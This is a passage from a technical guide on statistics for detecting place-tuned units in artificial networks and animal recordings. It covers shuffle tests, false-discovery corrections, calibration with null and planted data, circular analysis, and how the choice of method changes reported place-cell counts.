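With B shuffles, no p-value can be lower than 1/(B + 1). In a Benjamini-Hochberg test of m units at an FDR of q, a unit at this minimum passes only if at least m/(q(B + 1)) units pass in total. For 4,096 units and an FDR of 5 per cent, that is 81,920/(B + 1).

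| Shuffles | Smallest possible p-value | Units that must reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 812 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 9 |
| 81,919 | 0.000012 | 1 |

Suppose all 400 tuned units beat every one of 100 shuffles. About 37 untuned units do so as well, which makes 437 units at the smallest p-value. Although 92 per cent of these units are tuned, the procedure accepts none of them, because it needs at least 812 units at that p-value. To accept units at the next p-value, 2/101, it would need at least 1,623 units with p-values that low. With 1,000 shuffles, the same tuned units pass easily. A screen with 100 shuffles may therefore find no place units because it used too few shuffles, even if the layer contains many.

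With a Bonferroni correction, a unit can pass only with at least the 81,919 shuffles in the last row. Many animal recordings don't allow that many circular shifts. An average session in *INTENSE* had about 470 neurons and 17 behavioural variables, or roughly 8,000 neuron-variable pairs. Bonferroni would require about 160,000 shifts, but each recording allowed only a few thousand, so only a fitted curve could give p-values small enough to pass.

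The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid when shuffle p-values are coarse, although it loses power. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that for independent tests, the procedure keeps the FDR at or below m₀q/m even when the p-values can take only certain values.

A researcher can save computation by running most of the shuffles on promising units. Every unit first gets 100 shuffles. If ten or more of the shuffled scores reach the real score, the researcher stops testing that unit and keeps its p-value, which is at least 11/101, or 0.11. Such a unit cannot pass at an FDR of 5 per cent, since even the last rank has a limit of 0.05. About 90 per cent of untuned units drop out this way. All remaining units continue to 10,000 shuffles, and m stays at 4,096. In the layer with 400 tuned units, this takes about 8 million rate maps instead of 41 million.

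### Correlated units

Many units in a layer respond to similar features of the input, so their chance scores rise and fall together. This does not change the average number of false positives, but it makes the number in any one screen much less predictable.

If 4,096 independent untuned units are tested at 5 per cent, the number of false positives has a mean of 205 and a standard deviation of about 14. In an extreme case, the layer consists of 64 independent blocks of 64 identical units, so all the units in a block pass or fail together. An average of 3.2 blocks pass, so the mean is still 205 units, but the standard deviation is about 112. No unit passes in about 4 per cent of screens, and at least 384 pass in 10 per cent.

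Weaker correlations can have the same effect if they are widespread. If ρ is the average correlation between the pass-or-fail outcomes of two units, the variance of the count is

m × a(1 − a) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In the block example, most pairs of units are unrelated and ρ is only about 0.015. But 4,095ρ is 63, so the variance is 64 times as large as for independent units, and the standard deviation is eight times as large. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, likewise notes that a variance formula that assumes independent tests is inadequate for genetic studies.

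### Shifting the whole layer together

To measure this variability, the researcher applies each circular shift to all units at once. This removes the link between activity and position but preserves the correlations between units, because their relative timing stays the same. Giving each unit its own random shift still produces correct p-values for individual units, but it removes those correlations. Even two identical units would line up with different parts of the trajectory and get different chance scores, so the false positive counts would vary as if the units were independent.

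A null distribution for the number of passing units takes four steps:

1. Choose, say, 1,000 shifts, and score every unit after each one.
2. For each unit, rank the real score and the 1,000 shifted scores together.
3. For the real alignment and for each shift, count the units whose score is in their own top 5 per cent.
4. Compare the real count with the 1,000 shifted counts.

Suppose 384 units pass in the block example. With separate shifts, that looks like 13 standard deviations above chance. With shared shifts, about one shuffled count in ten is at least that high, so the result is no evidence that the layer contains any tuned units. Pseudosessions work the same way as shared shifts if each generated trajectory is used for the whole layer.

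The same counts can give a minimum number of tuned units. With independent units, chance alone produces more than 228 passes in less than 5 per cent of screens. So if 505 units pass, at least 277 are tuned, with 95 per cent confidence. If the chance counts vary as widely as in the block example, the limit rises from 228 to 384 and the minimum falls to 121. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2005) derived lower bounds that are valid under general and unknown dependence between tests, in *Lower bounds for the number of false null hypotheses*.

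Shared shifts also give a less conservative family-wise correction than Bonferroni. For each shift, the researcher records the highest score in the layer, then uses the 95th percentile of these maxima as the cutoff for every unit. If no unit is tuned, the highest score in the unshifted data exceeds this cutoff in about 5 per cent of screens. Tuned units can only raise the shifted maxima, which makes the test stricter. Z-scores are better than raw scores here, for the same reason as with pooled thresholds.

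Using the maximum automatically accounts for correlations between units. The block example has only 64 separate tests, so the cutoff corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0008 for each unit, roughly 66 times as large as Bonferroni's. This method also needs far fewer shuffles than Bonferroni, since 1,000 are enough to estimate the 95th percentile of the maxima.

### Benjamini-Hochberg with correlated units

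The proof above assumed independent units. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to a form of positive dependence, in which a higher score for an untuned unit never makes high scores elsewhere in the layer less likely. Normally distributed scores meet this condition in one-sided tests if no untuned unit's score is negatively correlated with any other score. The tuned units' scores can be correlated with each other in any way.

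Spatial information is harder to classify. It is not normally distributed, and like a two-sided test, it responds to preferences in opposite directions. It rises with any unevenness in the rate map, whether the unit prefers the north of the arena or the south, so two units with opposite preferences tend to get high or low chance scores together even though their activations are negatively correlated. Benjamini reported simulations and partial theory indicating that the original procedure also controls the FDR for two-sided tests of normal scores with any correlations, but there was still no complete proof in 2010. The procedure is therefore a reasonable choice for most layers.

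When the researcher cannot justify any assumption about the dependence, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is the safe choice. It replaces q with

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m)

and controls the FDR under any dependence. For 4,096 units the sum is about 8.9, so a target of 5 per cent becomes 0.56 per cent. The demand on shuffles rises by the same factor. With 1,000 shuffles, 728 units must reach the smallest p-value instead of 82, and with 100 shuffles the whole layer would not be enough.

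This correction can be stricter than Bonferroni. In the ten-unit example it accepts one unit, while Bonferroni accepts two. Bonferroni is also valid under any dependence, and any method that controls the family-wise error rate also controls the FDR, so Bonferroni may be better for a short list. For a closely related test, Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the worst case, in which the inflation reaches the full sum, as bizarre and rare in practice. The extra caution is more justified than usual in a layer where units compete, so that strong activity in one suppresses the others.

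A procedure that controls the FDR may still give a misleading result in a single screen. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* considers the case where all the tests are identical and every null hypothesis is true. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then keeps the FDR at exactly q, but it rejects either every hypothesis or none. With q = 0.05 and a layer of 4,096 identical untuned units, 19 screens out of 20 would find no place units and the other would find 4,096. A count from a highly correlated layer should therefore be reported with its shared-shift null distribution as well as the FDR.

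### Repeated chances to pass

So far, each unit has been tested only once. If a unit counts as tuned when it passes any of k independent tests, whether across sessions, time delays or scores, its false positive rate is 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

| Chances | a = 5% | a = 1% | a = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 58.2% | 15.7% | 1.7% |
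| 25 | 72.3% | 22.2% | 2.5% |

If a unit counts as a place unit when it passes any of four independent tests at the 5 per cent level, an untuned layer of 4,096 units yields about 760 false place units, compared with about 205 for a single test. In practice the tests usually overlap, so the false positive rate per unit lies between a, the threshold for a single test, and the figure in the table.

In their study of Alzheimer's disease, Rodriguez and colleagues gave each neuron four chances to pass, one per session. Even if none of the 226 neurons were tuned, between 11 and 42 would pass a 95th-percentile cutoff, depending on how similar the sessions are. Judging by the counts alone, most of the 34 grid cells and 31 border cells could have passed by chance. Requiring a pass in every session lowers the false positive rate, to 0.25 per cent for two independent sessions at 5 per cent each.

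The search over delays in *INTENSE* is a less obvious source of false positives. Calcium signals lag behind behaviour, so the software tries 17 or 25 delays between −2 and +2 seconds and keeps the one with the highest mutual information. It then compares this maximum with shuffled scores, each computed at a single shift without repeating the search. If the delays were independent, the nominal false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would become 1.7 or 2.5 per cent. Neighbouring delays are about a fifth of a second apart and give similar scores, so the increase is smaller, roughly fourfold by the paper's measurements.

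The researcher can correct for this by repeating the search on the shuffled data. After each shift, they score the same set of delays and keep the highest score, so that the real and shuffled maxima are chosen from the same number of scores. This would add little computation to *INTENSE*, because its Fourier method already stores the score at every shift. If the search instead compares scores with different scales, such as spatial information and the stability of the rate map, the researcher can take the smallest of the unit's k p-values, one for each score, multiply it by k, and use the result in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

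Choosing among layers inflates the count. Suppose a network has 12 untuned layers of 4,096 units, and the researcher reports the layer with the most units above the 95th percentile. If the units are independent, the reported layer has about 228 such units on average. With the 64-block structure it has about 400, nearly twice the number expected in a layer chosen in advance. Picking the best of several training runs or checkpoints inflates the count in the same way.

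### Whether to correct at all

*INTENSE* accepted neuron-variable pairs at a fixed p-value of 0.001 and deliberately did not correct for the number of pairs. With many behavioural variables, a family-wise correction lowers the cutoff sharply, and it lowers it further when a session has more neurons. The same relationship could then pass in a session with few neurons and fail in one with many. With 17 variables, Bonferroni's cutoff is about 0.00003 for 100 neurons and 0.000003 for 1,000.

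This is a fair objection to Bonferroni but not to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, where the cutoff is q × k/m and so depends on the share of units accepted, not their number. If a layer is ten times as large but has the same mix of tuned and untuned units, k and m both grow tenfold and the cutoff stays the same.

The correction would not necessarily have been stricter, either. When *INTENSE* compared mutual information with linear correlation, it left out position and tested the other 16 variables. By rank alone, mutual information found 22,402 pairs with p-values below 0.001. At that cutoff, about 480 of the roughly 482,000 pairs tested would pass by chance, which is 2 per cent of the number found. Applied to all sessions together, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5 per cent would have allowed a looser cutoff of at least 0.0023. However, this calculation assumes that the p-values are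 accurate, and they do not account for the search over delays.

Whether a unit passes still depends on the other units in the test. In a layer of 4,096, a unit with a p-value of 0.002 passes at an FDR of 5 per cent if at least 164 units have p-values that low. It would pass in a layer with 262 place units and fail in one with 100. This makes sense for controlling errors, since the same p-value is weaker evidence where tuned units are rare, but it complicates comparisons. If training increases the number of tuned units, the p-value cutoff also rises, and the count grows for both reasons. *A note on the false discovery rate* (2008) warns of similar misinterpretations when researchers compare gene-expression experiments by FDR, and recommends reporting p-values and effect sizes alongside it.

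Controlling the FDR across several pooled layers does not control it within each layer. Suppose one layer of 4,096 units has 2,000 tuned units, all with very small p-values, and another layer of the same size has none. Tested together at an FDR of 5 per cent, they share a p-value cutoff of about 0.013. The overall false share is below 4 per cent, but the untuned layer still produces about 52 false positives. A claim about a single layer therefore needs a separate test of that layer. If all 12 layers of a network are untuned and their results are independent, though, separate tests at 5 per cent still give a 46 per cent chance that at least one layer appears to contain a place unit.

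A fixed cutoff is often better for comparing layers or training stages, as long as the researcher also reports the expected number of false positives. At a cutoff of 0.001, about 4 untuned units pass in a layer of 4,096. If 240 units pass in one such layer and 12 in another, the estimated false shares are about 2 per cent and 34 per cent, so readers can see that the second count is much less reliable. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is better for producing a list of place units from one layer.

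All these corrections assume that the p-values are valid. A reviewer of *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* asked how its adjustment of the significance level, based on randomised data, related to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The researchers replied that they were correcting for samples that were not independent and p-values that were not uniformly distributed under the null, so they did not consider the procedure applicable. Suppose an invalid shuffle makes small p-values five times too common among untuned units. In the layer with 400 tuned units, 250 of them are accepted as before, but about 73 untuned units now pass too, which raises the FDR from 4.5 per cent to about 23 per cent.

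## Testing the whole procedure before trusting its counts

A researcher can check a screen's p-values, a step called calibration, by running the screen on data known to contain no tuning and counting the units that pass. If the threshold is a p-value of 0.001 and 5 of 1,000 untuned units pass, the real false positive rate is five times the nominal one.

The calibration run has to use every step of the real analysis, including the smoothing, any search over delays or scores, any fitted curve and any minimum effect size. A fault in one of these steps can cause untuned units to pass even when the shuffle is valid.

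### Three sets of null data

Because *INTENSE* did not repeat its search over delays on the shuffled data, the researchers measured the false positive rate of the full procedure on three sets of null data:

- All 64 recording sessions, with the behaviour circularly shifted by 25 to 75 per cent of the recording.
- 16 sessions that paired one mouse's neural activity with the behaviour of another mouse, recorded on the same day at the same frame rate.
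- Synthetic populations of neurons with no selectivity.

The table shows how many neuron-variable pairs passed per 1,000 tested. The nominal rate was 1 per 1,000.

| Criterion | Shifted behaviour | Mispaired mice | Synthetic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.001, delay fixed at zero | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| p < 0.001, best delay chosen | 5.1 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| p < 0.001, best delay chosen, at least 0.04 bits above chance | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

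The delay search raised the rate about fourfold, because each real score was the best across many delays, while each shuffled score came from only one.

At the nominal rate, about 2 per cent of the 22,402 pairs that passed by rank alone would be false. At the measured rates of 5.1 and 6.4 per 1,000, roughly 2,500 to 3,100 would be false, or 11 to 14 per cent. The measured rates apply only approximately to this count, because the calibration included position and used fitted p-values, and the count did neither.

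Requiring an effect of at least 0.04 bits, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.23 for normally distributed variables, removed more than 90 per cent of the false pairs. With this criterion, 9,598 pairs passed in the real recordings. *INTENSE* scaled up the rates from the shifted and mispaired data and estimated that 2 to 3 per cent of the 9,598 are false. The rate of 0.06 for synthetic neurons comes from a single pair, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

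These rates are averages over all the variables. Even with the minimum effect, the rates for spatial position, body direction and head direction exceeded 1 per 1,000 in at least one of the three conditions. This is probably because the software describes position with five numbers and direction with four, so information can arise by chance in more ways than it can with a yes-or-no variable. The overall rate therefore can't be used as the false positive rate for place cells, which needs its own calibration.

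### Null data that hide a fault

Calibration can miss a fault if the null data come from the same kind of shuffle as the test. Suppose the researcher uses circular shifts for both. Each null recording is then one more rotation of the original, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores of the other rotations. About 5 per cent of units will exceed the 95th percentile whether or not circular shifts are valid for the real recording.

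In the real recording, the untuned unit whose activation rises steadily during the agent's single crossing of the arena passes the shuffle test even at the 99th percentile. After a random circular shift, it passes in only 4 of 1,000 alignments, so this calibration would find no problem. If the researcher instead pairs the activity with a new trajectory generated by the same movement rule, the agent again crosses from west to east, and the unit passes every time.

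The shifted sessions in *INTENSE* could therefore reveal errors from the delay search but not from drift, while the mispaired mice could reveal both. The mispaired mice gave slightly higher rates, but they covered only a quarter as many sessions, so the difference may be due to chance.

If the network does not steer the agent, the researcher can generate as much null data as needed from new trajectories. With 20 new trajectories and a layer of 4,096 units, there are 81,920 tests, and about 82 should pass at a p-value threshold of 0.001. If 164 pass, the actual false positive rate is about twice the nominal rate. Correlated units make the count less certain, so the researcher should also report how much it varies between trajectories.

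Units in an untrained network can respond to position because their inputs vary with position, so the network is not a source of null data. Luo and colleagues found many units that met place-cell criteria in networks with random weights.

### A disputed calibration of replay tests

In replay detection, the real false-positive rate can be far from the nominal one. *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* used recordings from five rats that ran on two tracks. For each burst of activity while a rat was still, the researchers decoded a path from the spikes and scored how consistently the decoded position moved along the track. An event counted as replay if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of two sets of shuffled scores.

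To create null data, the researchers swapped cell identities, so that each spike train was paired with another cell's place field. The nominal false positive rate was 5 per cent, but 7.5 per cent of the randomised events from pauses on the track passed the test, as did 8.7 per cent of those from rest afterwards. Testing events more than once may explain part of the excess. The procedure tested each whole event at 5 per cent and could also test each half at 2.5 per cent, so the combined false positive rate could be up to 10 per cent.

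Across eight combinations of score and shuffle, the measured rate ranged from 2 to 18 per cent. One method compared the order of the spikes with the order of the place fields. Its rate was about 17 per cent when it used every spike, but between 5 and 6 per cent when it used only the median spike from each cell. Place cells fire in bursts, and the method counted the spikes within a burst as separate evidence.

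Differences of this size can reverse a comparison between methods. At the nominal 5 per cent level, a test with one shuffle accepted about 50 per cent of the candidate events, and a stricter test with two shuffles accepted about 40 per cent. After the researchers lowered each cutoff until 5 per cent of the randomised events passed, the one-shuffle test accepted 32 per cent and the two-shuffle test accepted 35 per cent.

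The adjustment also weakened the evidence for "preplay", in which cells supposedly fire in the order of a track before the animal has seen it. With the adjusted cutoffs, about 10 per cent of the events recorded before the rats had seen either track were significant under every method. Chance alone would produce about that many, because each event was tested once per track at the 5 per cent level.

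In the reviews published with *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, the reviewers unanimously rejected swapping cell identities to estimate a false positive rate. One pointed out that any shuffle may destroy structure that produces false positives in real data. For example, more excitable cells may have more place fields and fire more spikes in candidate events, and swapping identities breaks that link. The same reviewer worried that swapping place fields resembles the place-based shuffles in some of the tests, which would make those tests look better than they are. Another argued that each shuffle lets through different false events, so a lower cutoff does not remove their cause.

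The researchers replied that some empirical estimate was necessary because neither spikes nor decoded positions are independent samples. In support, they simulated ten neurons that fired in either a fixed or a random order, with 20 per cent of the events being true. At an FDR of 5 per cent, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepted about 900 false events when each neuron fired two spikes and about 1,700 when each fired three. Lowering the cutoff until only 5 per cent of random events passed reduced the number of false events to between 350 and 450.

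They also tried other null data. Place fields borrowed from a different recording session gave almost the same rates as swapped identities. Null data made by shifting place fields or spike trains gave much lower rates when the test randomised the same dimension (place or time). They concluded that swapped identities were imperfect but more conservative than these alternatives. They kept the method, but in the final paper they present the adjusted cutoffs as a way to compare detection methods, not as a substitute for suitable shuffles. One reviewer was still unconvinced after the first revision.

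The objections apply most strongly when calibration is used to show that a test is reliable. Null data may lack some of the structure that causes errors in real recordings, so a test with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent on null data may have a higher rate on real recordings. But a rate of 17 per cent on data with no real sequences is good evidence that the test is too lenient.

### Measuring power with planted units

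A screen could pass calibration by rejecting almost everything. To measure its power, the researcher adds artificial tuning of known strength and counts how often the screen finds it:

1. Pair the recorded activations with a new trajectory, which removes the tuning but keeps the activity realistic.
2. For a sample of units, choose a random location and raise the activation whenever the agent is near it, for example by half of the unit's standard deviation.
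3. Run the whole screen and record the share of these planted units that pass.
4. Repeat with weaker and stronger fields, and with narrower and wider ones.

The same threshold can have very different power for different kinds of tuning. In one benchmark, *INTENSE* planted several types of simulated neuron in 15-minute recordings and measured detection with F1, which combines the share of true pairs found with the share of detections that are correct. F1 was a perfect 1.00 for neurons tuned to head direction or to a discrete event, but only 0.66 for neurons tuned to speed. If nearly all the detections were correct, the test missed about half of the speed neurons.

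Planted units also show that a minimum effect size can lower the false positive rate but excludes real but weak tuning from the count. The true pairs detected in this benchmark carried only 0.004 to 0.07 bits above chance, and the researchers left out the 0.04-bit criterion because it would have removed 88 per cent of them. In the mouse recordings, only 5,297 of the 22,402 pairs that passed by rank exceeded 0.04 bits. Since roughly 3,000 at most were likely to be false, most of the 17,105 pairs below the cutoff were probably real.

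With both rates measured, the researcher can estimate how many tuned units a layer contains. If R of m units pass, the false positive rate is a and the power is w, then

tuned units ≈ (R − am) / (w − a)

In the layer of 4,096 units where 317 pass at the 99th percentile, a power of 70 per cent gives an estimate of (317 − 41)/(0.70 − 0.01), or 400 tuned units. A power of 50 per cent would give about 563. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted fields match the real ones, whose strength is unknown. A range of estimates for several plausible field strengths reflects this uncertainty better than a single number.

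### Confirming units on new trajectories

A unit that passed by chance is unlikely to pass again on independent data. The researcher can run the frozen network on a second set of trajectories and retest only the units that passed the first time. In the layer above, 37 of the 317 units are false positives. With a 99th-percentile threshold, fewer than one of them would pass again on average.

The second test also needs a much weaker correction. With new data, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can use m = 317 instead of 4,096, because the first selection does not affect the p-values of untuned units in the second test.

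Retesting units on new trajectories does not remove errors that recur in the new data. A unit tuned to heading will pass again if the agent still circles the arena in the same direction, and a unit that tracks time since the start of the episode will pass again if every episode begins in the same corner. Testing on the two halves of a single recording is a weaker check than using new trajectories, because slow drift can continue from one half to the other.

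Describing the units that pass also requires separate data. Selecting units and measuring them on the same data is often called *circular analysis* or double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) warned that this distorts the measurements and invalidates statistical tests unless the measured quantity is independent of the selection rule under the null hypothesis. In the paper, widely used analyses produced spurious effects when applied to pure noise.

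In the earlier example of exponential chance scores with a mean of 0.05 bits, the untuned units that exceed the 99th percentile have an average score of 0.28 bits. On a new trajectory, their average falls back to 0.05 bits. The average for weakly tuned units that pass also falls, but by less, because those units tend to be the ones whose scores were inflated by noise.

Place fields are subject to a similar bias. Suppose an untuned unit has a true average activation of 1 in each of 100 bins, and each measured average has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest measured average will be about 1.5, so the unit appears to have a preferred location where it responds 50 per cent more strongly. On a new trajectory, the average for that bin is about 1 again. The researcher should therefore choose the field's location on one set of trajectories and measure its strength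 on another.

### Why sorted heat maps show a diagonal band

Papers often display place units as a heat map in which each row shows one unit's activity along a track. The researcher scales each row from 0 to 1 and sorts the rows by peak position. The peaks then form a diagonal band, which looks like a population of place units that together cover the track.

Sorting produces this band even if no unit is tuned, because every row has a peak somewhere and sorting lines the peaks up. In the example with 100 bins, a row's highest average is about 1.5 and its lowest about 0.5. After scaling, the peak is 1 and the other bins average about 0.5. Smoothing the maps makes the band wider and look more convincing.

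The remedy is to sort the rows by their peaks in one half of the data and plot the other half. The band then disappears for untuned units, because the bins along the diagonal average about 0.5 like the rest of the map, but it remains for place units with stable fields. Zhang and Zador (2023) plotted neurons this way, sorting them by their peaks on even-numbered trials and showing their activity on odd-numbered trials. For a network, it is better to sort and plot with separate trajectories, for the same reason as in confirmation.

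Neuroscientists face the same problem with neurons that seem to fire in sequence over time. *Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory* acknowledged that sorting can create sequences in random data and reported that the bands in its recordings did not appear in shuffled data. *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* repeated its analysis of rat neurons after shifting their spikes in time. In the shifted data, the order of the neurons' peaks in 10-second delays no longer predicted their order in 5-second delays. The ratio of the band's height to the background was also higher in the real data than in the shifted data.

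A comparison with shuffled data is fair only if the researcher sorts each shuffled map by its own peaks. Sorting the shuffled data in the order of the real peaks removes the band from the shuffled map, whether or not the band in the real map is an artefact.

Researchers can also report a correlation alongside a heat map. *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex* correlated the maps from odd and even trials. For place units, researchers can correlate each unit's maps from two trajectories after subtracting the layer's average map. Without that subtraction, a preference shared by every unit, such as higher activity near the start of the track, would raise the correlation even if the units had no individual fields.

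### What to report

*INTENSE* released its recordings along with scripts that reproduce its results, and listed the settings and random seed they depend on. A paper that counts place units should do the same where possible, and should state:

- how the researcher generated the trajectories, how long they were, and whether the network was frozen and whether it steered the agent
- the score, the bins, the smoothing and the treatment of negative activations
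- the number of units in the layer, and the number left out with the reason
- the type of shuffle, the minimum shift and the number of distinct shuffles
- the p-value formula, the threshold, any minimum effect size, and the correction with the number of tests it covers
- every search over delays, scores, layers or checkpoints, and whether the shuffled data went through the same search
- the source of the null data, the number of null tests, and the share that passed for position alone
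- the strength and width of the planted fields, and the share that the screen detected
- the number of units that passed on the first trajectories and again on new ones
- the data behind each field size, average score and heat map
- the score and p-value of every unit tested, including those that failed

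## How the reported share of place units changes with these choices

Reasonable detection methods can produce very different shares of place cells from the same data. Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells*, applied four published methods to the same calcium recordings from four mice. The share of neurons classified as place cells ranged from 3.9 to 47.0 per cent depending on the method, and only 1.1 per cent of neurons passed all four.

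### Four methods on the same recordings

The mice ran along a 200-centimetre virtual corridor in eight sessions of about 45 minutes. Each method starts from a neuron's rate map.

- The Peak method takes the highest value in the map. It shifts the neuron's activity in time by at least 5 seconds, 500 times, and accepts the neuron if its real peak is in the top 1 per cent.
- The Information method uses the same shifts but scores spatial information, and accepts a neuron in the top 5 per cent.
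- The Stability method correlates the maps from the two halves of the session. For comparison, it correlates the neuron's first-half map with the second-half maps of other neurons, chosen at random 100 times. The real correlation must exceed the 95th percentile of these.
- The Combination method requires a field between 20 and 120 centimetres long, at least four times as much activity inside the field as outside, and a clear response on at least 20 per cent of runs. It then cuts the activity into chunks and shuffles them 1,000 times. A neuron passes if fewer than 5 per cent of its shuffled copies meet the same requirements.

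The table gives the share of neurons that passed in the recordings, averaged over sessions, and the share that passed in a simulation where fields varied widely in width, strength and reliability.

| Method | Recorded neurons | Simulated cells |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 47.0% | 65.6% |
| Peak | 34.5% | 40.2% |
| Stability | 16.5% | 27.8% |
| Combination | 3.9% | 10.2% |

The first two methods use different thresholds as well as different scores, so the 12.5-percentage-point gap between them does not measure the effect of the score alone. Comparing the two scores would require the same percentile for both.

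The Combination method gives clearer evidence because Grijseels and colleagues changed one part of it at a time. Loosening its fixed requirements barely affected the share of recorded neurons that passed, but replacing its chunk shuffle with the Peak method's time shift raised the share from 3.9 to 14.8 per cent. They explain that the chunk shuffle disrupts the link between activity and position less than the time shift does. With the chunk shuffle, more shuffled copies of a place cell therefore still look like place cells, and the real neuron fails the test.

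The Stability method uses an unusual null, built from other neurons instead of shuffled copies of the same neuron. It tests whether a neuron's map resembles itself more than it resembles other neurons' maps. If most units in a layer prefer the same part of a track, their maps correlate with each other, which raises the threshold, and well-tuned units can fail.

### Simulated cells with known tuning

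Grijseels and colleagues simulated populations of 20 place cells and 80 untuned cells to find out which methods make which errors. They built the trajectories from recorded runs of mice. Each place cell had a bell-shaped field 50 centimetres wide, and the activity of the untuned cells was only noise.

The Peak and Information methods found nearly all the place cells. Their false positive rates were about 1 per cent for Peak and 5 per cent for Information, as their thresholds imply. The Combination method accepted no untuned cells but found only 79 per cent of the place cells at best, and fewer than half after ten runs along the corridor. It found none when the fields were narrower than 40 centimetres or wider than 160.

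The Stability method also found the place cells, but its false positive rate rose with the number of runs and reached 24 per cent at 100 runs. The paper calculates this rate by dividing the false positives by the number of untuned cells, but treats it as the share of accepted cells that are false, and so understates the problem. With 80 untuned cells, a rate of 24 per cent means that about 19 are accepted along with the 20 real place cells, so nearly half of the accepted cells are false. The same calculation gives a false share of about 17 per cent for the Information method and about 4 per cent for the Peak method.

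The number of runs can also distort a comparison between groups. If one group of mice runs less, the Combination method will miss more of its place cells and the Stability method will accept fewer of its untuned cells, so both will count fewer place cells in that group even if the true numbers are equal. The same could happen when comparing two networks mapped on trajectories of different lengths.

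In the simulation in the table's last column, all 100 cells were tuned. Each had a field with randomly chosen properties, and some fields were so wide, weak or erratic that few researchers would call the cell a place cell. The methods classified between 10 and 66 per cent of the cells as place cells. Differences of this size can therefore arise without any false positives, because the methods differ in how wide, weak or erratic a field they accept.

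Grijseels and colleagues expected from their first simulation that the Stability method would accept more recorded neurons than the Peak method, but it accepted fewer than half as many. They found that many of the rejected neurons had a field that moved, appeared or vanished during the session, and the first simulation had not included such changes. Comparing odd with even runs, instead of the two halves of the session, would let many of these neurons pass. A significance test cannot determine whether they should count as place cells, because that depends on how place cells are defined.

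### Whether the methods select the same neurons

The table compares the share of recorded neurons that passed both methods in each pair with the share expected if the methods selected neurons independently, which is the product of their separate shares. If the methods differed only in strictness, every neuron that passed a stricter method would also pass the more lenient ones.

| Pair of methods | Passed both | Expected if independent |
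|---|---|---|
| Peak and Information | 28.7% | 16.2% |
| Stability and Information | 12.8% | 7.8% |
| Peak and Stability | 11.1% | 5.7% |
| Combination and Information | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Peak and Combination | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Stability and Combination | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Grijseels and colleagues found significantly more overlap than expected by chance only between Peak and Information, and concluded that the other methods pick out largely independent populations. That conclusion seems too strong, because every pair overlaps 1.6 to 2.1 times as much as expected if the methods were independent, and the shares do not vary enough between sessions to explain the excess. With only eight sessions, a real association can easily fail to reach significance.

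The overlaps also suggest that the methods are partly nested. The Information method passed 47 per cent of all neurons, but it passed about 83 per cent of the Peak neurons, 78 per cent of the Stability neurons and 82 per cent of the Combination neurons. The strict methods overlap less with each other, and only 28 per cent of the Combination neurons passed the Stability method. Two studies that use different strict criteria may therefore describe mostly different cells, while a lenient method would have included most of both groups.

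### The case for the Peak method

Grijseels and colleagues recommend the Peak method for most calcium imaging studies. In their simulations it had few false positives and still detected place cells when the fields varied moderately in width, strength and position. They also prefer it because it does not equate place cells with spatial information, since a neuron whose activity climbs steadily along the corridor carries a lot of information about position without having a distinct field.

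The Peak method's advantage over the Information method is less certain than the recommendation suggests. The Peak method had fewer false positives, probably because its threshold was the 99th percentile instead of the 95th, according to the paper. The simulations did not compare the two scores at the same threshold. They also covered only a one-dimensional track, generated each cell independently and, in most runs, gave the untuned cells no activity beyond noise. The recordings provided no independent way to tell which neurons were truly place cells. Some neurons that passed the Peak method had unstable fields, so the researchers suggest checking the accepted cells afterwards. They also advise first testing any method on simulated cells based on the animals' own movements, and they released code for this.

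The Peak method also works for artificial units with negative activations, without rectification or an offset. Adding a constant to a unit's activation raises the real peak and every shuffled peak by the same amount, so the p-value does not change. However, the method misses a unit that is active everywhere except in one place, because its map has a clear dip but no distinctive peak.

### Weakly tuned cells account for much of the disagreement

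The choice of score matters most for cells with weak tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared rat and human recordings using the scores common in each field. Rodent studies usually rely on spatial information together with a measure of stability. Studies of human patients usually rely on analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares variation between locations with variation between repeated visits to the same location. Their analyses and simulations showed that spatial information mainly reflects how far the peak rate exceeds the average, while ANOVA reflects how consistent the response is from trial to trial.

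The two can diverge widely. Suppose an agent passes through four bins ten times. One unit has an activation of 8 in the first bin on five passes and 0 otherwise, so its average map is 4, 0, 0, 0. A second unit has an average map of 6, 5, 5, 4, and its activation in each bin varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | Spatial information | ANOVA ratio (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong but unreliable unit | 2.00 bits | 9 |
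| Weak but consistent unit | 0.01 bits | 27 |

The first unit has well over a hundred times as much spatial information, but the second has three times the ANOVA ratio. A fixed cutoff on spatial information would accept the first unit and reject the second, and a strict enough ANOVA would do the opposite. Many frozen networks have no internal noise, so their units respond almost identically each time the agent returns to the same place with the same inputs. A test of consistency, such as the ANOVA, can therefore accept units with very slight tuning.

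Zhang and colleagues found a wide range of tuning in rats, including neurons that scored highly on both measures. The human recordings lacked these strongly tuned neurons, and their scores clustered at the low end of both scales. Both species had neurons with weak but consistent tuning, so a method that counts only strongly tuned neurons as place cells would exaggerate the difference between the species in the number of place cells. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the tasks differed, so the remaining difference may not be purely biological.

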